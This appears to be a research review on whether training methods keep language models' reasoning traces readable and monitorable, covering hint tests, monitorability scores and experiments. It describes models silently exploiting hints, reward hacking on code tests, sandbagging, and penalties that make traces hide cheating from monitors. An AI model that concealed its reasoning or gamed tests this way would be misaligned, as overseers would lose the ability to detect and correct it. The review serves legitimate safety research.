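The Qwen3 filter is stricter than a check on the answer because it removes guesses, contradictions and unreadable text. Reinforcement learning can go wrong when a reward model evaluates the traces. In MiniMax-M1's training, the reward model gave longer traces higher scores, the policy learned to exploit this, and the developers had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly.

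These practices limit what we can learn from a released model's traces. The traces may be readable because reinforcement learning didn't change their language, or because the developer filtered or rewrote the text or rewarded readability. Developers of closed models usually publish even less about their training, which makes Claude's good results in Jose's study hard to interpret.

### Supervised safety training and OpenAI's o3

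Supervised training doesn't always make traces more readable. In o3's traces, words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions" appear where they make no ordinary sense. In its answers to GPQA questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text. In one trace, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on.

One of the researchers who studied these traces argues that supervised safety training caused much of the repetition. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to train o3 to solve problems, then fine-tuned it on traces that reason about safety rules. Traces from before the safety training contain far less of this repetition, but some words in them had already acquired new meanings, so they aren't ordinary English.

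If this account is right, reinforcement learning changed the vocabulary and supervised training made the traces more repetitive. Imitation reproduces whatever is in its data, so a dataset of o3's own traces could have passed on the odd phrases along with the safety reasoning. Filtering might not have helped much if nearly every trace contained some of those phrases. But the evidence compares one model before and after a stage of training. OpenAI has not published a version of o3 that skipped the supervised part of that stage, so something else in the safety training could have caused the added repetition.

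Imitation can also carry a style from one generation of models to the next. Some commentators suspect that OpenAI trained later models partly on o3's traces, which would explain why GPT-5 shares some of o3's vocabulary. Anthropic has reportedly said that it stopped rewarding traces directly with Claude 4.5, but still began training by fine-tuning on traces from earlier Claude models. If so, the new models could inherit a readable style without further pressure towards it.

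### Is drift the default?

In 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether reinforcement learning on outcomes makes traces unreadable unless a developer intervenes. They disagree about whether words will usually shift in meaning until people can no longer follow the reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour, though neither side believes that models are inventing a whole new language.

The case for drift begins with R1-Zero and o3, whose traces became hard to read after heavy reinforcement learning. In o3, the changes in meaning appeared while OpenAI was training the model to solve problems, before the safety stage. Outside evaluators also found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5, although the foreign words often made sense in context. On this view, some models have readable traces because their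 developers shaped them, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic, for instance, has acknowledged that its graders could see the traces in some training episodes.

Sceptics reply that o3 is the exception. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models write traces much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero, with almost no pressure towards readability, seems to have stayed more readable than o3. The sceptics think that readability depends on details such as the traces a model starts from, and that o3's language reflects a flaw in its training. They also object that the case for drift is hard to test if its supporters assume that the developer of every readable model intervened.

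This objection is fair, but it applies to both sides. If developers don't disclose how they treated the traces, a readable model is weak evidence both that drift is rare and that intervention was necessary. Apart from Jose's result for R1, the evidence for severe drift comes mostly from OpenAI's models, which may share training data and so shouldn't count as several independent cases. Outcome rewards seem to allow drift and sometimes produce it, but the evidence is too thin to say how often an untreated run would end in unreadable text.

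### Human solutions against reinforcement learning

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. Sullivan and Koller trained the same small models with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and measured how well other models could follow the traces. However, the fine-tuning data was GSM8K's human-written solutions, so the models learned to imitate people rather than their own filtered samples.

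They also offer a proof that reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift while supervised fine-tuning does not. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as its divergence from human language, averaged over questions:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer allows the model to put nearly all its probability on a trace that no person would write, as long as the right answer follows. Supervised fine-tuning has a fixed target, and a model that fits this target at least as well as the starting model did can only be a limited distance from human language.

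The proof of the second result doesn't extend to filtered imitation with a strict check. It assumes that the target gives some probability to every text, including wrong answers, but a strict check gives failed texts zero probability. As a model approaches the filtered target, it stops writing the wrong answers that people sometimes give, and its drift under this definition grows without limit.

The same feature of the definition weakens their third result, that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can earn. Suppose people answer 17 × 6 correctly 99% of the time and wrongly 1% of the time. A model that writes the same correct solutions in the same words, but gives the wrong ones a total probability of one in a million, has a drift of 0.08 nats. Drift rises without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, although a reader would find its traces ordinary. Sullivan and Koller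 acknowledge that the divergence can come from the answers alone but argue that this still counts as language drift. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish that keeping traces readable must reduce accuracy.

The experiment used three base models, each trained with five random seeds per method. Legibility was measured by cutting each trace at ten points and asking three small chat models to guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. In the table, a negative gap means the chat models followed the reinforcement-learning traces less well than the imitation traces.

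| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility gap, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

For Llama and Gemma, the gap remained when the compared versions had similar accuracy, so it doesn't simply reflect how much each model had learned. Qwen showed almost no gap, which the authors attribute to its already being able to solve many of the problems. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its first answer instead of inventing another question. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and the authors think this produces new language as a side effect. This is more a plausible guess than a finding because it rests on only three models, but it fits Jose's report that traces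 get worse on harder questions.

The drift was mild, and a person could still follow nearly all of the text. In one trace, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning called a $100 grooming bill the cost of the dog, and in others it restated every quantity in long, stiff sentences. The models also relied on their traces. When Sullivan and Koller swapped in a trace from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell in every model. In the loan experiment, by contrast, most of the trace was dispensable.

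Separate Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Models trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds were worse at following each other's traces than models trained by imitation were. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, because all the imitation runs copied the same human solutions. Filtered imitation would give each run its own dataset, so those runs could drift apart too.

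Training on human solutions consistently moves the model's wording towards human wording, whereas training on its own filtered samples moves it only towards its earlier wording. The chat models used as readers may also have seen GSM8K solutions during training, which would make that style easier for them to continue. For both reasons, the readability gap between these two methods is probably larger than the gap between reinforcement learning and filtered imitation.

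Comparing R1-Zero with the final R1 doesn't isolate the effect of filtered imitation. R1-Zero was trained from a bilingual base model for thousands of updates, with no reward for clear language. R1 was first trained on tidy traces and later imitated a dataset from which its developers had removed the messy ones. Either step could explain why R1's traces are more readable, so filtered imitation that checks only the answer might not have the same effect. Training length is another confound, because filtered imitation usually runs for a few rounds, which gives the traces less time to drift.

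## Do the traces still show what the model is doing?

The traces often still show what the model is doing, but even a clear trace can leave out or contradict what the model does. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from Qwen3.5-9B. In the prompt, the model was the product manager of a VPN app that collects its users' data, and downloads might fall if the app's description didn't stress privacy. The model wrote in an easy-to-follow trace that it must refuse to pursue downloads through deception, but then answered that the main selling point should be privacy because the app protects user data.

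The evidence on policy-gradient training is mixed. Some models' traces became more informative during training, while other models learned to use hints or cheat on tests without mentioning it. There is hardly any evidence on filtered imitation, because few researchers have studied it.

### Why a readable trace can mislead

Training shapes a trace to help the model reach a high-scoring answer, but a monitor reads it for another purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual objective does not reward the model for preserving information that only a monitor needs.

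The trace may also have little to do with the answer, because the model can still take information directly from the prompt while writing the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for a faithful trace. The trace should contain enough information to predict the answer, the prompt should add almost nothing to that prediction, and changing the trace should change the answer. A trace that argues for one answer fails the second condition if the model then copies a different answer from a hint in the prompt.

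These conditions can miss some concealment. Suppose a hint suggests 112 for 17 × 6, and the model changes a step of its arithmetic to reach 112 without mentioning the hint. The trace predicts the model's answer, and the model may rely on it, but a reader would see only an arithmetic mistake.

Missing steps don't always matter, though. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. For this reason, OpenAI measures monitorability and treats faithfulness as important only where it affects monitoring.

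### Hint tests

In a typical hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint toward a different answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, another model judges whether the trace acknowledges the hint. When Jia and colleagues ran such a test on science questions, the judges found an acknowledgement in 89.4% of the switches by Qwen3-8B and 54.3% of those by a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate R1.

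A model may leave a hint out of its trace without concealing its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can still be faithful. For example, the hint may lead the model to look at option B again and find a good argument for it, and the model may then choose B because of that argument.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes hint tests among its 13 evaluations. In some evaluations, researchers change the prompt or the environment, and a monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the model. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict from the trace whether the model did something researchers can check directly, such as cheating on a coding task.

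### The g-mean² score

OpenAI summarises a monitor's performance as

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the behaviour that the monitor does not flag. If 50 of 100 traces come from runs where the model cheated, and the monitor flags 40 of those and 5 of the others, the score is $\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}=0.8\times0.9=0.72$. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its TNR is zero.

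*CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why g-mean² is better than F1, a common score that combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. In the example it is 0.84, but if only 5% of runs involved cheating and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, F1 would drop to 0.43, while g-mean² would still be 0.72. This matters when comparing a model before and after training, since training often changes how much it misbehaves.

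Hint tests need a correction, because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer for its own reasons. Let $p_0$ be the rate of that answer without the hint and $p_1$ the rate with it. The full formula is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\min\Big\{1,\frac{\text{TPR}}{R}\Big\}\sqrt{\text{TNR}_1\,\text{TNR}_0}\qquad\text{with}\qquad R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

where $\text{TNR}_1$ covers the hinted runs that ended in a different answer and $\text{TNR}_0$ covers the runs without a hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 50 of 100 with it. If 20 of those 50 would have happened anyway, the hint caused the other 30, so $R=0.6$. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, TPR is 0.48, and dividing by $R$ raises it to 0.8. With both true negative rates at 0.9, the score is again 0.72.

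The correction assumes the best case, in which all 24 flags fall on the 30 answers that the hint caused. But as many as 20 of the flags could fall on the other answers, in which case the monitor caught only 4 of the 30. Its true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 80%. Fu and colleagues derive these two bounds and show that the choice between them can reverse a result. On one task, a training method raised their score by 12.45 points with the upper bound and lowered it by 6.22 with the lower one.

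### OpenAI's models

OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

One test measured whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The score seemed to fall late in training, but Guan and colleagues later attributed the fall to noise. At that stage of training, the prompt rarely made the model sandbag, so many of the apparent cases were chance differences between two sets of 30 samples. Their new procedure uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the prompt had an effect and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems pass the first check, which is too few to report a score. The test therefore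 no longer shows a decline, but it can't show that monitorability held up either.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. To study the effect of model size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same problems. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one size didn't fit the trend well.

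In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. Astra tends to use fewer reasoning tokens, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, even when the monitor could also see the model's actions.

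Astra can also do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute of how well models solve competition maths problems with no trace. The institute estimated that Astra can solve half of the problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes, though some test problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI researchers attribute the loss of monitorability to greater capability rather than direct pressure on the traces or changes in architecture. Some outside observers doubt this because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. Without a comparison that changes only the amount of reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much that stage contributed to the drop.

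### Early gains on small models

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied the early rise in more detail in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
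|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat too high, because choosing the best checkpoint from a noisy series favours scores that noise has raised. But monitorability clearly depends on the training data. Instruction-following problems, where a program checks whether the answer obeys stated constraints, helped most. Training on them for 600 steps after training on everything else raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. Training Qwen3-4B on science problems reduced its monitorability on code and sandbagging tests.

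Problem difficulty also affected the smaller model's average score, which ended at 0.21 after training on maths problems it usually failed, compared with 0.39 after easy problems. Capability and monitorability were only weakly related and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

Raising the maximum length of training responses from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI found longer traces easier to monitor, but it varied how long a finished model reasoned, whereas this experiment varied how much room the model had to ramble during training. Rewarding brevity directly can also make traces worse. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a reward that favoured short correct responses, and the score of its traces on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale that combines completeness and clarity. Further training to make the traces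 more informative about the outputs recovered 56% of the drop in score and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju suggest that the early gains in monitorability come mainly from falling entropy. As training narrows a model to fewer patterns of reasoning, those patterns may become easier for a monitor to interpret. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for the smaller model. If this explanation is right, filtered imitation could bring similar gains, since RAFT++ lowered token entropy even faster than GRPO did. No one seems to have tested whether it does, and any such gain would come with less diverse reasoning.

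Their attention measurements are less reassuring. Models with higher scores paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but their answers paid less attention to the trace. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the hint without relying on the reasoning around it. As a check, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B this measure mostly agreed with g-mean², but for the smaller model the agreement varied between subjects. These results are all correlations, so they don't establish what caused the gains.

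### Shortcuts that models stop mentioning

Ordinary GRPO can also make shortcuts harder to see. Jia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed wrong hints, but the rate at which it mentioned the hint in its traces was low and unstable. In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model had to repair code and received reward for passing visible tests. Instead of repairing the code, it often wrote a table of the expected outputs, and it almost never mentioned this plan in its trace.

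Unlike these tasks, the third did not invite cheating. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary maths problems with no hints, then tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint when it followed one. This agrees with the small late decline after maths training in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, but not with the early rise. The starting models may explain the difference, since both models in that study had already learned to write long reasoning traces and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not.

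The researchers largely prevented silent hint use by changing the update. They computed the reward as usual but let only the trace positions contribute directly to the change in weights. About 90% of the traces that followed a wrong hint in the maths test then at least contained the hinted value, and accuracy without hints was as good as under ordinary GRPO. The model still followed wrong hints about as often. Policy-gradient training therefore doesn't make silent hint use inevitable, even when the reward depends only on the answer.

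In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to exploit hints silently and invent plausible reasoning. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned a hint. The result shows that a small model can learn this behaviour when trained to do so deliberately, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would arise by accident.

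Another group compared reinforcement learning with prompt optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the system prompt to earn more reward while the weights stay fixed. They used three tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint, another rewarded agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users, and the third encouraged a model to overlook mistakes in its own work. When the two methods led to similar rates of hacking, the optimised prompts usually described the hack, while the traces of models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently.

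The comparison favours prompts by design. A prompt has to contain any strategy it teaches, whereas training can put a strategy directly into the weights. The researchers also chose tasks in which a model could hack without reasoning about it. In two of the three tasks, the prompts earned less reward than reinforcement learning. Filtered imitation also changes the weights, so it has no special protection against unstated strategies.

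### Which stage of training introduces concealment?

Most experiments start from a model that has already been through several kinds of training. Arav Dhoot instead tested OLMo-3 at four published stages. He planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata and ran each version 20 times on each of 100 questions. The pretrained model could usually answer these questions without the hint. Concealment is the share of hint-following runs whose traces hide the hint's influence.

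| Last stage of training | Hint-following | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 10% | Highest, mostly because of formatting failures |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly double, the highest | 43%, the lowest |
| Preference training | Slightly lower | Above 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | Lowest | About the same as after preference training |

In this model, concealment rose during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, and reinforcement learning left it nearly unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, pointed out that it conflicted with the metadata, and chose the hinted option anyway. After preference training, it more often changed its arithmetic or reinterpreted the question until the hinted option seemed correct. A smaller test on other questions showed a similar but noisier pattern.

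The concealment rate can rise even when the number of hidden cases falls. Suppose a model follows the hint in 18 of 100 runs and conceals this in 8 of them. After more training, it follows the hint in 12 of 100 runs and conceals this in 7. The rate has risen from 44% to 58%, but there is one fewer hidden case. Training may have removed the open cases first.

During supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3 learned to imitate other models' reasoning instead of its own successful attempts, so the good result after that stage isn't evidence for filtered imitation as defined here. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers collected prompts and traces from other open projects, and used another model, QwQ-32B, to generate full traces where existing ones were incomplete. The tendency of OLMo-3's traces to acknowledge hints could come from those models, or from learning to write an orderly trace at all.

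### KL penalties and innocent-looking traces

A KL penalty limits drift in a model's language, but preliminary experiments from 2026 suggest that it can also make traces less honest. Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on coding problems that it solved less than 2% of the time. In the prompt, they described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them, but they rewarded it only for passing the tests.

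The model learned to cheat with or without the penalty. In all three repetitions, the runs with the penalty produced more traces that didn't match the code, and these traces typically didn't mention the cheating. Without the penalty, the traces usually described what the model was doing. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model often hid its cheating even without the penalty, and the rate of hiding rose to nearly 100% with the penalty.

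A likely reason is that the starting model rarely writes that it is about to cheat, particularly when the prompt forbids it. The model is therefore penalised for an unusual trace if it hacks openly, and for an unexpected jump from innocent reasoning to cheating code if it hacks silently. If the penalty for the jump is smaller, training favours silent hacks. This can happen only with hacks that the model can carry out without reasoning about them. Applying the penalty to the code alone cut the rate of mismatched traces by about half, so the penalty on the trace tokens seems to be only part of the cause.

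Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 2% of the time, cheats with an innocent-sounding trace 3% of the time and cheats openly 1% of the time. In the idealised theory, exact filtering raises these to 33%, 50% and 17%, so hidden cheating is still three times as common as open cheating. The best possible model under a KL penalty has the same ratio. Staying close to the starting model therefore preserves its habits, honest or not. A developer who uses filtered imitation can at least remove samples whose trace and code disagree, if its checks can find them.

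The experiments are a weak basis for general advice because the same few exploits worked on every problem and a language model judged whether the traces were honest. As a side effect, the models that described their cheating openly did worse on broader tests of misaligned behaviour. The researchers suspect that a model may absorb bad behaviour more deeply when it reasons about it, so a more revealing trace doesn't necessarily come from a better-behaved model.

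### Traces after filtered imitation

No published study appears to have run hint tests on a model before and after STaR or RFT. In the expert-iteration experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scratchpad showed signs of the hacking, but the researchers did not measure how well a monitor could detect it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) includes a baseline model fine-tuned on its own correct samples. However, the paper is about whether the steps of a trace are hallucinated, and a trace with no false statements can still omit a hint.

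Fu and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods. For the supervised version, they gave a copy of the starting model private instructions to explain how the prompt had influenced it. Another model screened the resulting traces for unclear explanations and for answers that didn't match the reasoning, and made small corrections to some. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce the retained traces without those instructions, much as STaR deletes its hints. The reinforcement-learning version used GRPO with a reward of 4 when the model did what the added text encouraged and openly gave that text as the reason in its trace. If the model did only one of the two, the reward was −2.

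The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. The first number in each cell is based on the upper bound on detection, and the second on the lower bound.

| Model | Before training | Supervised version | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.9 / 69.4 | 83.0 / 78.2 | 83.8 / 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 / 68.3 | 75.5 / 72.3 | 74.3 / 68.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 45.8 / 36.6 | 65.3 / 50.6 | 76.3 / 61.6 |

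Both methods raised both scores for all three models, and neither was consistently better. The comparison isn't controlled, because supervised training made four passes over its data while reinforcement learning made one, and the researchers spent more effort tuning the supervised version. More importantly, both methods selected or rewarded traces for openness. STaR and RFT don't, so they would keep a trace that uses a hint without mentioning it as readily as one that mentions it.

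## Does pressure on answers spread to the trace under both methods?

In principle, pressure on answers spreads to the trace under both methods. Both train the trace according to how the output is judged, so a developer who discourages something in the output may also discourage the model from writing it in the trace. Experiments have demonstrated this effect, called feedback spillover, under policy gradient. For filtered imitation, the support is a mathematical argument, since nobody appears to have run the same experiments with a filter.

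### Two routes from the output to the trace

Let $z$ be the trace and $y$ the output that follows it. The model's probability for the whole text is $p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$, so with a reward $R(y)$ that depends only on the output, the policy gradient is the average of

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\;+\;R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first term changes how likely the trace is, even though the reward is computed without the trace. Suppose half of a model's traces mention a hint, and the output mentions it after 80% of those traces and after 10% of the others. A developer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the output mentions the hint. The average penalty is then 0.8 for traces that mention the hint, 0.1 for those that don't, and 0.45 overall. Traces that mention the hint are therefore penalized 0.35 more than this baseline, so training makes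 them rarer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* calls this conditional feedback spillover, because it arises from the output's dependence on the trace.

The second term teaches the model to write a more acceptable output after a given trace. But the same weights produce both the trace and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its outputs may start to avoid it everywhere. This is parametric feedback spillover, and it could occur even if the trace had no influence on the output.

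There is a remedy for each kind. To deal with shared weights, the developer can use one model to write the trace and another to write the output, an arrangement called mind and face. To deal with the first term, the developer can split the reward into a part for completing the task and a penalty on the output, and leave the penalty out of the trace's update:

$$R_{\text{task}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\;+\;\big(R_{\text{task}}(y)+R_{\text{penalty}}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

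This second remedy is called reward targeting. The trace still learns from success at the task.

### Output penalties in three tasks

The researchers tested spillover and both remedies on three tasks and averaged every result over ten runs. A monitor applied the same check to the trace as to the output, but its result on the trace never entered the reward.

In the first task, the model worked in a terminal and had to submit the answer to a puzzle by calling a Python script. The stored answer was random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the script. The second task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial. In the third, the correct option was also random, and a hint in the prompt revealed it.

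| Task | Model | Penalised in the output | Effect of the penalty on the trace | Effect of both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the answer | No spillover, high reward |
| Factoring | A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned, same reward |
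| Question with a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions as frequent as without a penalty, but reward near zero |

In the first and third tasks, the models kept using the stored answer or the hint but wrote about it less. In an earlier version of the terminal experiment, the model often claimed that it couldn't read the script but read it in the same turn. The penalty also lowered task success by 11 percentage points in those runs. One run four times as long recovered part of the loss, and by its end the monitor hardly ever detected the behaviour in the traces.

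The remedies worked less well on the questions with hints, where either one alone kept the hint visible in the trace but lowered the reward, and the two together nearly eliminated the reward. A plausible reason is that it is harder to keep the hint out of an output when the trace before it discusses the hint openly. The paper's abstract says the remedies improve both monitorability and performance, but this is true of only two of the three tasks.

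The factoring task is also weaker evidence than the other two. The penalised behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative, so if a trace doesn't contain it, the behaviour didn't occur. The researchers have conceded that this is not obfuscation and that the word "obfuscate" in the title invites the confusion. The task does show that a penalty on outputs can change how a model reasons. The model ignored worked examples of a method that avoids the expansion until the penalty pushed it away from its usual method.

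In all three tasks, the model could succeed without writing down what disappeared from the trace. The researchers say their results don't contradict earlier findings that models tend not to hide reasoning they need to write out. Spillover may therefore mainly affect what a model chooses to mention, such as a hint or an intention, and have much less effect on long calculations it can't do without a trace.

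### The same routes under a filter

Replace $R(y)$ with 1 for an output that passes a check and 0 for one that fails. The average imitation step becomes

$$\frac{1}{P}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes}]\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

Both terms remain, and only the factor $1/P$ is new, as in the basic comparison of the two methods. In the hint example, a filter that discards outputs mentioning the hint keeps 10 of the 50 traces that mention it and 45 of the 50 that don't. Training on the kept texts lowers the share of traces that mention the hint from 50% to 18%, although the filter was applied only to the outputs.

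Exact filtering stops there, but in the same example policy gradient keeps lowering the share of traces that mention the hint. If the model has one adjustable logit for mentioning the hint in the trace and a separate one for mentioning it in the output after each kind of trace, that share is about 10% when 90% of outputs are clean, and it is still falling.

Fitting a fixed dataset may also limit parametric spillover. The kept traces are part of the training target, so on the training problems the model is trained to keep mentioning the hint in 18% of its traces, whatever it has learned about outputs. New problems have no such target, so the habit of avoiding the hint could spread from outputs to traces. Restarting from the base model doesn't remove this risk, because even the last round alone trains the same weights on both traces and outputs.

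### What a developer can change in a dataset

A developer who filters has the samples before training, and so can treat the trace and the output differently. The simplest step is to leave the trace tokens out of the loss. This removes the first term, but the model then learns nothing about reasoning from those samples. A better option is to train on the trace tokens of every sample with the right answer, but on the output tokens only when the output also passes the second check. If right answers are equally common with and without a mention of the hint, half the traces still mention it after training. This is the imitation counterpart of reward targeting, and it requires only a list of which tokens count towards the loss. Shared weights remain a problem, as they do under policy gradient.

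Editing the outputs avoids selecting traces by the outputs that follow them, because the developer deletes only the sentence about the hint and keeps the trace. Rewriting the traces, as DeepSeek-AI did to make R1's more readable, is riskier if the aim is honesty. The rewritten trace didn't produce the answer, so it may describe reasoning that the model never used.

A developer can also choose the clearest of several correct traces for each problem. This works well if "clear" means free of repetition and unneeded switches between languages. But suppose one trace tidily derives option B and another admits picking B because of a professor's note. A grader will probably call the derivation clearer, and the filter will then discard the trace with the admission.

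### A filter that reads the trace

Suppose a model solves programming problems that have a weak test suite. Of its samples, 10% are honest and pass, 40% are honest and fail, 45% cheat and say so in the trace, and 5% cheat without saying so. The developer can filter on the tests alone, or also discard any trace in which the model says it cheated.

| | Honest, passes | Honest, fails | Stated hack | Unstated hack |
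|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 40% | 45% | 5% |
| Keep everything that passes | 17% | 0% | 75% | 8% |
| Keep passes without a stated hack | 67% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The model cheats in 33% of samples after training with the stricter filter, compared with 83% after the plain one. A monitor reading the traces would catch 90% of the hacks before training and after the plain filter, but none after the stricter one. Under the stricter filter, unstated hacks become more than six times as common as before training. This filter also treats any hack it fails to recognise in a trace as unstated, so it keeps traces that describe the hack in euphemisms as well as those that don't mention it.

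The filter limits the shift. It keeps 15% of the samples, so no text can become more than 6.7 times as probable as before, and the KL divergence is 1.9 nats. If an unusual way of disguising a hack appears once in 10,000 samples before filtering, it would appear about once in 1,500 afterwards. Further rounds on new problems would repeat the selection.

A penalty applied over many policy-gradient updates has no such ceiling. Consider an example with the same idealised dynamics as before, where passes without a stated hack get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. If all the honest passes use one approach, unstated hacks fall to about 1% of samples by the time 99% of samples get the reward. If the honest passes are divided equally among ten approaches, unstated hacks rise to about 95%, because the unstated hack starts at 5% and each honest approach at 1%. The second case is probably closer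 to real programming tasks, because one hack often works on many problems. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI showed in 2025 that training against a monitor of the trace can leave bad behaviour in place where the monitor can't detect it.

### Filtering inside policy gradient

A filter on the trace can also be used within policy gradient. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used one to remove what they call reasoning theater, the text a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. To find it, they interrupted traces after each step and told the model to answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct forced answer as theater. They trained a probe on these labels, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and then froze it.

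During GRPO, a frozen copy of the starting model reads each new trace and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score $\bar p_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the sample loses both its reward and its advantage:

$$\tilde r_i=\mathbf{1}[\bar p_i<\tau]\,r_i\qquad\qquad A_i=\mathbf{1}[\bar p_i<\tau]\;\frac{\tilde r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r)}$$

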